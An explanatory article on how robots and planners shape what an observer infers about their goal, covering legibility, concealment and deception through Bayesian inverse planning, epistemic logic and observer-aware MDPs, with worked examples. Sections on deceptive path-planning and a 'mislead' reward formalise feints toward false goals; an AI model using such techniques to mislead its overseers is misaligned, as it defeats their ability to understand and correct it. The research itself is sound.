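# Planning what an observer will infer about your goal: nested-belief goals in epistemic planning and probabilistic inverse planning

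## Background: acting in front of someone who is guessing your goal

People who watch an agent act can often work out its goal, and an agent that knows this can choose its actions with their conclusions in mind. Researchers in robotics and automated planning study how a machine might do this. For example, a robot arm that shares a workbench with a person is easier to work with if the person can see early which object it is reaching for. An agent may also want to hide its goal. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations while an observer waits to learn which one, in order to send an assassin there.

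A planner can produce such plans using either probability or logic. The probabilistic approach models the observer as assigning a probability to each possible goal. The logical approach expresses the desired belief as a formula and searches for actions that make the formula true.

Both require an actor and an observer. The actor, here a robot R, plans and acts. The observer, O, watches R without knowing its goal, but has a finite list of candidate goals, which are the goals R might have. In goal inference, which much of the literature calls goal recognition, O uses the actions it has seen to form a belief about which candidate is R's actual goal.

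It also matters whether O assumes that R knows O is watching. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) uses Cohen, Perrault and Allen's 1981 distinction between keyhole recognition, in which the observer watches an agent going about its normal business, and intended recognition, in which the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of methods address the keyhole case and assume the actor is unaware of the observer. Neither case covers an actor that knows it has an observer and wants to mislead it. Such an actor benefits from a keyhole observer, who takes every move at face value.

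### Three things behaviour can do to an observer

Behaviour is legible if it lets the observer infer the true goal, preferably early. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a taxonomy of the field's overlapping terms, defines legibility as reducing ambiguity over the goals the agent may be pursuing. Timing matters because, as Masters and Sardina point out, an observer who sees a whole path sees it end at its goal, so every path reveals its goal by the last step. The actor can influence only how long the observer stays in doubt or in error before that.

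Concealment is behaviour that leaves the observer undecided among the candidate goals. Misleading makes the observer believe the actor has a goal it does not have. Masters and Sardina take this pair from the general theory of deception, where concealment is usually called dissimulation ("hiding the real") and misleading is called simulation ("showing the false"). Their definitions overlap because a step dissimulates whenever some other goal looks at least as probable as the real one, so every step that simulates also dissimulates. It is simpler to use "concealment" only when the observer is undecided and "misleading" only when the observer is mistaken. Chakraborti and colleagues swap the meanings of simulation and dissimulation.

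Newer work often handles all three together. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) defines an illegible trajectory as one that either delays a correct guess or causes a wrong one. Its planner has a strategy for each, called "ambiguous" and "decoy". The robot may have several observers at once, each with its own field of view, and may have to reveal its goal to some while hiding it from others. In the paper's figures, the legible path to a goal bends away from the other candidates, while the decoy path heads for a false goal before curving round to the true one.

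### Goals about facts and goals about beliefs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes plans, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. A planning task has an initial state, available actions and a goal, which is a condition that the final state must satisfy. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. If several plans reach the goal, a planner usually looks for the one with the lowest total cost.

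Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, describes a father whose daughter's birthday present is at the post office. His goal is to be at home with the present wrapped, and a four-action plan achieves it: go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, and wrap it.

This goal concerns only facts about the father and the parcel. Bolander then adds the condition that the daughter does not know her father has the present. The four actions still bring the parcel home, but they now solve the task only if she doesn't see him carrying it. This kind of planning is called epistemic planning. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) describes its goals as typically being statements about what one or more agents know or believe.

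A belief goal is a planning goal expressed as a formula about what some agent believes. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017) give an example in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* whose three versions closely resemble legibility, concealment and misleading. Agent a wants to learn the same secret in each version, and only the condition on agent b's beliefs differs: a may want b to know that she has learned the secret, not to know that she has, or to believe that she has not.

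Describing misleading behavior requires an operator for belief rather than knowledge, because in the standard logics nobody can know something false. If R's goal is A, no plan can make O know that R's goal is B, but O can still believe it. Let $g_A$ stand for "R's goal is A", $g_B$ for "R's goal is B", and $B_O$ for "O believes that". Then $B_O g_A$ means "O believes that R's goal is A".

The word "goal" now has two uses. R has a place it is trying to reach, which $g_A$ describes and O is trying to guess. R may also have a goal about O's beliefs, such as $B_O g_A$. A robot travelling legibly to A has both goals, so its plan must get it to A and lead O to believe $g_A$ on the way.

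### Beliefs about beliefs

The sentence "R wants O to think that R's goal is A" contains a fact about R, $g_A$ ("R's goal is A"), and O's belief in that fact, $B_O g_A$, which is a first-order belief. To choose actions that produce this belief, R has to predict what O will think. This prediction is a second-order belief, a belief about another agent's belief, written $B_R B_O g_A$ ("R believes that O believes that R's goal is A").

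Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, analyze the sentence in nearly this way. They start from "O thinks that R's goal is G", put "R thinks that" in front of it to get the second order, and then replace "R thinks that" with "R's goal is that" to get legible planning. This replacement explains why a plan's reasoning and its goal can differ in depth. The belief goal $B_O g_A$ contains a single belief operator. R's wanting is not part of the formula; it consists in the planner having that formula as its goal. The second level appears only in R's reasoning about which actions will work.

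Psychologists have studied the same nesting of mental states in children, but they don't all count the levels the same way, as Hayashi notes in a review of research on recursive mental states. For Perner and Wimmer (1985), "John thinks the ice-cream man is in the park" expresses a first-order belief, and "John thinks that Mary thinks the ice-cream man is in the park" a second-order one. Goals complicate the count slightly, because having a goal is arguably a state of mind too, so "O believes that R's goal is A" could count as two levels. Persiani and Hellström count it as one. Under their convention, $g_A$ is a plain fact, like the ice-cream man's location, and only the belief operators add to the depth.

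### A robot with three ways to begin

A small example shows all three kinds of behaviour. R stands at one end of a hall, with goal A in the far left corner and goal B in the far right. R can first move left, along the wall on A's side; right, along the wall on B's side; or straight ahead, along a middle route that forks only near the end. The table gives the lowest possible cost of the whole journey for each first move.

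| R's first move | Total cost if the goal is A | Total cost if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| left | 5 | 8 |
| middle | 4 | 4 |
| right | 8 | 5 |

O knows these costs, sees the first move, and beforehand thinks A and B equally likely.

Suppose R's goal is A. If R starts by going left, its journey has a total cost of 5, which is 1 above the minimum for reaching A. Starting left on the way to B would give a total cost of 8, which is 4 above the minimum for B. Left is therefore a much smaller detour for A, so O leans towards A and the move reveals R's goal. Starting with middle conceals the goal, because middle is the lowest-cost first move for both A and B, so O learns nothing from it. Starting with right is the mirror image of starting with left, so O leans towards B and R has misled it.

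O's reasoning here depends on allowing for some inefficiency, as the usual approach does. An observer who expected perfect efficiency would never expect anyone to choose left, since middle is more efficient whatever the goal, and so could infer nothing from seeing it. According to *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026), the framework that Ramirez and Geffner proposed in 2009 and 2010 treats a goal as more likely if the observed actions fit an optimal or near-optimal plan for reaching it. A Bayesian observer uses the size of the detour to assign a probability to each goal.

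The three openings also differ in how much they add to R's journey. When the goal is A, concealing adds nothing, revealing adds 1, and misleading adds 4, which doubles the total. Masters and Sardina note that in path-planning, too, a deceptive path can be optimal if it is an optimal path to several goals. The extra 1 for revealing fits Persiani and Hellström's results on standard planning problems, where more legible plans were generally less efficient, though some domains left much more room for legibility than others. The ordering of the three openings is specific to this table. If the middle route were blocked, the left route would be both the optimal way to A and the one that reveals the goal.

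The example also separates legibility from predictability. If O already knew that R was going to A, O would expect middle, the efficient choice. Middle is thus the predictable move, but it gives the least information to an observer who doesn't know the goal. Earlier writers had often described legible motion as a result of predictable motion. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) instead defines predictability through the inference from a known goal to the expected motion, and legibility through the opposite inference, from the observed motion to the goal. Its experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict.

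### Two lines of work

This subject draws on two traditions, and that paper is an early work in the first, the study of robot motion that expresses its purpose. *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015) soon followed, studying robots that convey false information or hide their goal. It began with how humans would deceive and then developed a mathematical model. The second tradition, plan recognition, is older and studies how to infer an agent's goals and plans from its actions. Its early methods matched observations against a library of known plans. From 2009, Baker and colleagues, and Ramirez and Geffner, did without the library and judged each goal by how efficiently the observed behaviour would reach it. Masters and Sardina then reversed the method. If an observer ranks goals by likelihood, an actor can look for the path on which its real goal ranks low.

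Epistemic planning developed separately. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) combined automated planning with dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how actions change what agents know and believe. Each action is described by an event model, which includes who can tell what has happened. They wanted planners to take account of what other agents know, including what they know about each other's knowledge, as well as simple facts about the world. A typical test case is a false-belief task from psychology, in which Sally leaves the room, Ann moves a marble from Sally's basket to a box, and the solver must work out where Sally will think the marble is when she returns. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) formalised this task in the same logic, along with a second-order version about chocolate. Sally's belief depends on what she was in a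 position to see, and nobody has to infer Ann's goal. When Bolander and Hansen (2020) listed the abilities a socially competent robot would need, they included goal recognition separately from automated planning and epistemic planning, as a problem that AI had only partly solved.

Probabilistic inverse planning has a detailed account of how an observer infers goals from actions, and epistemic planning has a precise language for beliefs about beliefs. Applying both to R and O raises three questions. First, how much of O's thinking can a modeller express in each: a degree of leaning towards A, an outright belief, or the reasoning that leads from the move to the goal? Second, where does nesting enter, given that R's belief goal may be one level deep while the reasoning behind it is two levels deep? Third, why can the same actions serve opposite aims? O sees the move but not the goal, so moving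 left makes O think of A wherever R is heading. The move is therefore an honest first step if R is going to A and a feint if R is going to B.

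## How a probabilistic observer infers a goal from actions

When R moves left in the hall, O leans towards A. With a Bayesian model of O, a planner can calculate how far. The model starts from a prior, which is the probability O gives each candidate goal before R moves, here 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. It also needs likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability that R would make a certain move if it had a certain goal. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability O gives each goal after seeing the move:

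$$P(A \mid \text{left}) = \frac{P(\text{left} \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(\text{left} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{left} \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

The denominator only makes the posteriors for A and B add up to 1. How much O's opinion changes depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. If R is twenty times as likely to go left when heading to A as when heading to B, seeing it go left multiplies O's odds on A by twenty. If O started at even odds, its probability for A rises to about 0.95. If it started at 0.1, the same move raises it to about 0.69.

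O sees R's moves but not their probabilities, so inverse planning derives the likelihoods from a model of how R plans. O considers what a sensible agent would do if it were heading for A, does the same for B, and compares both with what R did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) likens this to vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics. Graphics computes an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer infers the goal from the actions.

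### Better moves are exponentially more likely

The usual assumption is that R is noisily rational: it can make any move, but the more a move costs, the less often R makes it. Let $\Delta_g(m)$ be the extra cost of move $m$ for goal $g$. This is the cost of the cheapest journey to $g$ that begins with $m$, minus the cost of the cheapest journey to $g$ overall. The noisy-rationality likelihood is then

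$$P(m \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta_g(m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\beta \Delta_g(m')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the moves open to R. Papers on the subject call this a Boltzmann distribution or a softmax.

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly O expects R to avoid extra cost. Each additional unit of cost divides a move's probability by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$, O expects R to move at random, so O learns nothing about R's goal from its moves. As $\beta$ grows, O expects R to choose the lowest-cost move almost every time.

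Applied to the hall, the formula gives these values:

| R's first move | Extra cost if the goal is A | Extra cost if the goal is B | P(move given A), β = 1 | P(move given B), β = 1 | Posterior for A, β = 1 | Posterior for A, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 4 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| middle | 0 | 0 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| right | 4 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

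Even if R's goal is A, O expects R to go left only about a quarter of the time. Going left is still strong evidence for A, because O would expect it far less often if R's goal were B.

The last column shows how much O's posterior depends on $\beta$. R makes the same move, but if O expects a clumsier robot (a lower $\beta$), the posterior reaches only 0.68. As $\beta$ grows, the posterior after left approaches 1, although O expects to see that move less and less often. The calculation fails only if O allows no error at all, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero.

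When R makes several moves, the posterior after each one becomes the prior for the next. A single step often changes the observer's belief only a little. Miura and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* uses a maze from Baker and colleagues in which a first step south has a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. After seeing that step, an observer who initially considers A and B equally likely gives A a probability of only about 0.6.

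For longer paths, *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer model that does not need R's whole history. The cost of R's path so far is the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels out. For each candidate, the observer roughly compares the cost of reaching it from the start with the cost of reaching it from R's current position. A goal becomes more probable if R has come closer to it than to the others. Different paths from the start to the same position therefore give the same posterior.

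### Getting the likelihoods from an ordinary planner

The hall is small enough to list every cost in a table. In a larger task, an automated planner can compute the costs. Ramírez and Geffner introduced this approach in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009). Their first method accepted a candidate goal if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions in the order they were observed. In the hall, this method would reject both goals after a move to the left.

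Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this yes-or-no test a year later with a comparison of two costs for each goal $g$. One, $c(g, \text{seen})$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order. The other, $c(g, \text{not seen})$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood depends on the difference:

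$$P(\text{seen} \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,[c(g,\,\text{seen}) - c(g,\,\text{not seen})]}}$$

After R moves left, the difference is 5 − 4 = 1 for A and 8 − 4 = 4 for B. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are about 0.269 for A and 0.018 for B, and the posterior for A is 0.94. This is slightly below the softmax result of 0.95 because this formula compares going left with only the best alternative, while the softmax compares it with every other move.

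An unmodified planner can find both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning task for each observed action. A marker becomes true only when the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner then solves the task twice per goal, once with the last marker required to be true and once with it required to be false. The plan may contain other actions between the observed ones, so the method still works if the observer missed some of the agent's actions.

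Comparing against plans that avoid the observed actions, and not just against the best plan, can also help distinguish between goals when those actions are optimal for all of them. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that can only move horizontally or vertically and has three possible goals above it, one straight ahead and two off to the sides. Its first step is upwards, which is on an optimal route to all three goals. But avoiding that step would require a longer route only if the goal were straight ahead, so the step favours that goal.

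Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge a weakness in the method. It compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. Suppose a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions. Those actions should then be a third as likely as their absence, but the formula assigns both the same probability.

The method was tested on six sets of problems, using computer-generated plans. With 30% of the actions visible and an optimal planner, the true goal was always among the top-ranked candidates in five of the sets, and 93% of the time in the sixth. But the optimal planner was slow, taking about 21 minutes per case in a block-stacking task with 20 candidate goals. A greedy planner took 53 seconds but put the true goal at the top only half the time.

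Persiani and Hellström use a ratio where Ramírez and Geffner use a difference. They divide the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions, then make the likelihood proportional to $e^{\text{ratio}/\tau}$. A low temperature $\tau$, like a high $\beta$, means that O expects an efficient actor. After a move to the left, the ratio is 4/5 for A and 4/8 for B. The posterior for A is 0.95 with $\tau = 0.1$, as in the table, and 0.57 with $\tau = 1$.

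*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiments by Vered and Kaminka in 2017 showed that a cost ratio can rank goals much as the cost difference does, but the two can still give different probabilities. Suppose a long corridor in front of the hall added 100 to the cost of every journey. The differences would not change, so an observer who uses them would still reach 0.94 after a left turn. The ratios would become 104/105 and 104/108, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the posterior would fall from 0.95 to 0.57, so the same turn would reveal little about R's goal to an observer who uses ratios.

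### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with human judgements in three experiments. The first used 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The instructions told the 16 participants that the dot was an alien. A wall, either unbroken or with a gap, stood in its way. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

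When the alien walked around a wall with a gap in it, participants thought goal B less likely than when the wall was solid. An alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. Participants were evidently comparing the path with the other routes the alien could have taken, as inverse planning requires.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the judgements with three inverse-planning models and a rule of thumb based only on the latest move. The table gives the correlation between each of these and people's answers.

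| Model of the alien | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| a goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| a final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each column fits very well, but the observer in the hall example is the fixed-goal model in the top row, which has the lowest correlation in all three experiments. If an alien sets off as if towards A and then turns to B, a fixed-goal observer has to treat one part of the path as a mistake. Participants changed their minds quickly, as if the alien had changed its goal. This could matter a good deal to an actor, because an early signal or feint will soon stop influencing an observer who readily forgets old evidence.

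The rule of thumb also did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. Its failures came from a small group of cases in which the latest moves suited A and B equally but the earlier path pointed to A. In these cases, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gave the two about equal probability. The experiments favour inverse planning over the rule of thumb, but the two methods gave similar answers for most paths in the first experiment.

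The best-fitting value of $\beta$ also varied. For the best model in each experiment, it was 2.0 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the value may be low in the second experiment because participants were told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. So $\beta$ describes what the observer expects, and one sentence in the instructions may be enough to change it.

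### What later experiments support and qualify

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied goal inference using Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares. In a preregistered study, 95 participants first solved puzzles themselves and then guessed which of two targets another player was aiming for. Bayesian models with some non-standard assumptions again matched people's guesses well. Participants favoured the easier target before seeing any move. A prior based on the length of the shortest solution correlated at 0.91 with these initial guesses, whereas most earlier models had treated all goals as equally likely.

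The choice of likelihood made a larger difference. Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which assumes that the actor plans its whole route in advance, fitted clearly worse than simulations of a planner that works out its route as it goes. Zhang and colleagues had put the formula at a disadvantage by designing many of the maps so that the observed moves suited both targets equally well. Even so, people drew conclusions from moves that would be uninformative if the actor planned optimally. Their confidence in an easy target also rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a quick move but only to 0.75 after a slow one, although adding timing to the models did not improve their fit overall. In some situations, a robot that moves ambiguously could still reveal something about its goal by hesitating.

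The approach has also worked outside simple grids. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, showed 60 people an agent rearranging toy blocks. Participants inferred either which of two structures the agent was building or which of two first actions it had taken. In the model, a plan's probability falls exponentially with the kinetic energy it takes. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.88, and it did better than simple geometric rules, a vision-language model and a version of the same planner without gravity. An observer has to consider how blocks fall to see that removing one so that others drop into place is an efficient plan.

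All these studies measure whether a model predicts what people conclude, but *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) gives some evidence on whether those conclusions would be correct. In this work on machines that help a person steer, an observer infers the person's target using a noisy-rationality likelihood based on how far each input deviates from the direct line. After calibration on 1,968 cursor paths, the observer identified the target in 194 new paths with 74.6% accuracy a quarter of the way along, 91.2% halfway and 98.7% at three quarters.

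### What the observer has to know already

O can compute a probability from a single move only because the model provides a lot of information beforehand, including the list of candidate goals. Meneguzzi and colleagues define the task so that the true goal is on this list. If R were going to a third place, C, O would still divide all its belief between A and B, and a move to the left would still make it 95% sure of A.

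O also needs R's action model, meaning the moves R can make and what each one does. In the simplest version, O assumes that R sees the whole environment. If R didn't know about the middle route, going left would be its best way to A, and O would misread it as a detour. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) relaxes this assumption with a model that infers an agent's goal and beliefs together, using the same kind of exponential likelihood.

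The observer must also assume the right action costs, which needn't be physical. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reports two studies, with 481 and 237 participants, in which people read stories about sharing food. Readers inferred different desires and different amounts of effort depending on how close the two characters were. They treated awkwardness as a cost. When two people in a formal relationship bit into the same burrito, for example, readers were more inclined to explain it by supposing that the utensils were far away.

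Researchers can fit $\beta$ to people's answers, as Baker and colleagues did, or fix it in advance, as *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) did by using 0.5 in all four of its experiments. Shah and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the exact value of their equivalent parameter. The value can still matter to an actor, because a high correlation shows that the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's, but not that they are at the right level. If R wants O to be at least 90% sure of A, it matters whether going left yields a probability of 0.95 or 0.68.

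The single number $\beta$ is also a crude description of human error. If a driver regularly overlooks one kind of obstacle, raising or lowering $\beta$ won't capture the pattern. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that standard methods assume people act at least approximately optimally, although decades of research show otherwise. It models limited attention explicitly and tries to infer a person's particular biases from their behaviour.

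Baker and colleagues did not tell their participants the alien's costs or the rules governing its movement. They argue that people supply such assumptions themselves, and say that future work should test this directly. When R plans to optimise O's posterior, it must estimate what O assumes about R's costs and movement.

O is a keyhole observer because it assumes that R chooses its moves only to reach its goal. In the likelihood, a move's probability depends on the costs of the journey to $g$, and no term represents what R wants O to think. Miura and Zilberstein place the work of Baker and colleagues and that of Ramírez and Geffner in the keyhole setting.

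This leads O to misunderstand R even when it infers R's goal correctly. Suppose R is going to A and turns left to make that clear. O treats the extra cost of 1 as noise, a small mistake by R, and infers from it that R is going to A. In Miura and Zilberstein's example, an observer who suspected a trick might instead take a move towards Y as a sign that the real goal is X.

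## Planning to shape the observer's probabilities

If R knows how O infers goals, it can calculate in advance what O will believe at each step of any plan. R can then choose the plan that leads O to the beliefs R wants. To do this, R needs a way to turn O's changing posterior into a single number it can maximise, and to weigh that number against the cost of the journey.

### Scoring a whole path

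The legibility score that Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2013 rewards an inference that is both early and confident. It averages the observer's probability for the true goal $G^*$ over the whole path $\xi$, and gives more weight to the early part:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

Here $\xi_{0 \to t}$ is the part of the path that the observer has seen by time $t$, and $T$ is the duration of the whole path. The weight $f(t)$ falls steadily to zero, so revealing the goal just before arrival adds little to a path's score.

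We can apply the score to the hall by treating each unit of cost as one step. If R takes the middle route to A, O's probability for A stays at 0.5 for three steps and rises to 1 on the last. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 0.55, whereas a plain average would be 0.625. If R goes left instead and O's probability stays at 0.95 until R arrives, the score is 0.95.

A robot arm has infinitely many paths to choose from, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start with one trajectory and make small changes that raise the score. When the arm is reaching for the object on the right of two, the changes gradually bend its path further to the right, away from the other object. Animators exaggerate movements in a similar way to make a character's intentions clear, but the robot's exaggeration results from maximising the score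 and was not explicitly programmed.

The optimiser can also exaggerate too much. Suppose the hall had a fourth opening that added 10 to the cost of reaching A and 16 to the cost of reaching B. With $\beta = 1$, taking it would raise O's probability for A to 0.998, higher than going left would. Yet O would expect a robot heading for A to make this move only about once in 30,000 times. O's model includes only the two goals, so A gets nearly all the probability, whereas a person might conclude that the robot was broken.

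Dragan and Srinivasa therefore restrict the optimiser to a "trust region", which excludes paths that are too inefficient for the observer to expect. Their user studies, first reported in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), supported this limit. Optimised paths inside the region were significantly more legible to people, but paths outside it confused them and left them significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

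### Convincing the observer first

R can also treat communication as a task to finish before it turns to its real goal. MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, describe an actor that keeps signalling until the observer's belief passes a threshold. The probability $b(G^*)$ of the true goal must exceed that of every other candidate by at least 1 divided by the number of candidates:

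$$b(G^*) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} + \max_{G' \neq G^*} b(G')$$

With two candidates, the lead must be at least 0.5, so O must give the true goal a probability of at least 0.75. In the hall, moving left passes this test if $\beta = 1$. If $\beta = 0.25$, O gives A only 0.68, and R would have to keep signalling. The planner prefers plans that keep O's belief in the true goal closest to certainty, on average over the steps.

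Until it reaches the threshold, the actor doesn't have to make any progress towards its goal. In one example, a robot arranges lettered blocks to spell either BASH or HABS, and its goal is BASH. The most efficient start for both words is to pick up H and put it on the table, so the observer would learn nothing from that. The robot instead picks up S, which is an efficient first action only for BASH, and builds ASH on top of the B. The only thing it can do then is take the A off again. If the observer might still be unsure, the robot can put the A back and repeat the signal. MacNally and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which an adult repeatedly bumped into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that he wanted to put something inside.

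They compared the transparent planner with LAMA, a standard planner that simply pursues the goal, in nine domains and counted how many actions each needed to reach the threshold. All the observers were simulated. When the observer compared costs using Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the transparent planner needed 44% to 85% as many actions as LAMA, depending on the domain. When the observer used Ramírez and Geffner's earlier yes-or-no test, the transparent planner needed 37% to 83% as many.

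A third observer judged goals by landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal must include. The transparent planner lost its advantage with this observer, needing about as many actions as LAMA in five domains and between 34% and 92% more in the other four. It had planned for an observer that compares costs, and its repeated signals delayed the landmarks this observer relied on. MacNally and colleagues describe the planner as overfitting to cost-based observers. The result shows that a plan's legibility can depend heavily on modelling the observer correctly, even when no deception is involved.

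### Rewards that depend on beliefs

In 2021 Miura and Zilberstein proposed a framework that covers legibility, concealment and misleading, and also allows for actions that go wrong. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. In an ordinary MDP the reward depends on the state of the world and the agent's action. In an observer-aware MDP, it can also depend on what the observer believes. The full definition is a tuple

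$$M = \langle S, A, T, \gamma, \iota, \Theta, B, R \rangle$$

whose letters are unrelated to the robot R and the goals A and B in the hall:

- $S$ is the set of states, such as the robot's possible positions, and $A$ is the set of actions.
- $T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.
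- $\iota$ is the initial state.
- $\Theta$ is the set of types the agent might be. In the hall there are two, "going to A" and "going to B".
- $B : H^* \to \Delta^{|\Theta|}$ is the belief function. $H^*$ contains every finite history of states and actions, and $\Delta^{|\Theta|}$ contains every way of dividing probability among the types. For each history, $B$ gives the belief that the observer would hold after seeing it.
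- $R : S \times A \times \Delta^{|\Theta|} \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward for taking an action in a state while the observer holds a certain belief.

The planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards up to some time limit. The actor sees the state of the world and knows its own goal, so the model has to track only the observer's belief.

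In principle $B$ can be any function from histories to beliefs. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use a Bayesian observer with the noisy-rationality likelihood. After each step, the observer's probability for type $\theta$ changes according to

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; \hat{T}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid \theta)\; \hat{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that an agent of type $\theta$ would choose the action, and $\hat{T}$ is the probability that the action would then have the result the observer saw. The hats mark these as the actor's assumptions about how the observer reasons. If the observer can see only where the agent ends up, and not which action it attempted, the formula adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led there.

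Types can also describe what an agent is able to do. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a robot picks up an oddly shaped block and puts it down to show an observer, who isn't sure whether it can handle the block, that it can. Another type can represent an agent that acts at random. Penalising the observer's belief in this type discourages strange behaviour, much as a trust region does. In their maze example, an agent heading for A detours south to show that it isn't going to B. Adding the penalty to the legibility reward makes the detour smaller.

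The reward decides which belief the actor tries to produce. For legibility, Miura and Zilberstein use the distance between the observer's belief $b$ and the ideal belief $b^*$, which gives the true goal a probability of 1. Misleading can use the probability of a chosen false goal, and concealment can use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all candidates are equally likely:

$$r_{\text{legible}}(b) = -\sqrt{\sum_{\theta} \big(b(\theta) - b^*(\theta)\big)^2}$$

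$$r_{\text{conceal}}(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta)$$

$$r_{\text{mislead}}(b) = b(\theta_{\text{false}})$$

If R is going to A and $\beta = 1$, its first move in the hall earns these rewards:

| R's first move | O's probability for A | Legibility reward | Concealment reward | Misleading reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| middle | 0.50 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
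| right | 0.05 | −1.35 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Each reward is highest for a different move. Entropy gives left and right the same low value, because O is equally sure of its conclusion in both cases. An actor that maximises entropy therefore has no reason to prefer a mistaken observer to a correct one.

### Why a hidden goal needs a task reward

An actor that cares only about entropy can stand still. Waiting is no more efficient for A than for B, so O learns nothing from it. R would earn the highest concealment reward at every step without going anywhere. Miura and Zilberstein point this out and conclude that the reward must also include the original task.

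Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, write the combination as a weighted average of a task reward $R_d$ and a belief reward $R_b$:

$$R(s_t, a_t, b_t) = \lambda R_d(s_t, a_t) + (1 - \lambda) R_b(b_t)$$

Suppose each step in the hall costs 1, whether R walks or waits. By waiting one more step, R gains $1 - \lambda$ from O's uncertainty and loses $\lambda$ in cost. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the gain always exceeds the loss, so R should put off its journey for as long as it can. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, R should set off at once along the middle route.

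The same weight, $\lambda$, determines whether R should make a detour, either to signal its goal or to feint. If the belief reward counts only once, for the first move, a legible R should go left instead of taking the middle route when $\lambda$ is below about 0.39. A misleading R should go right only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.10, mainly because the feint is a much larger detour than the signal.

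The 2024 model also lets the actor send messages. In one example, an actor in a maze is going to C, one of five possible goals, and can send messages about the colour or shape of its goal. It first walks in a direction that makes B and D unlikely. It then sends "green", which counts against E, and finally "square", which counts against A. If it had sent "green" at the start, the observer would have been left with A, C and D. Because the actor plans its movements and messages together, it can save each message until its movements have ruled out the goals that the message would leave open.

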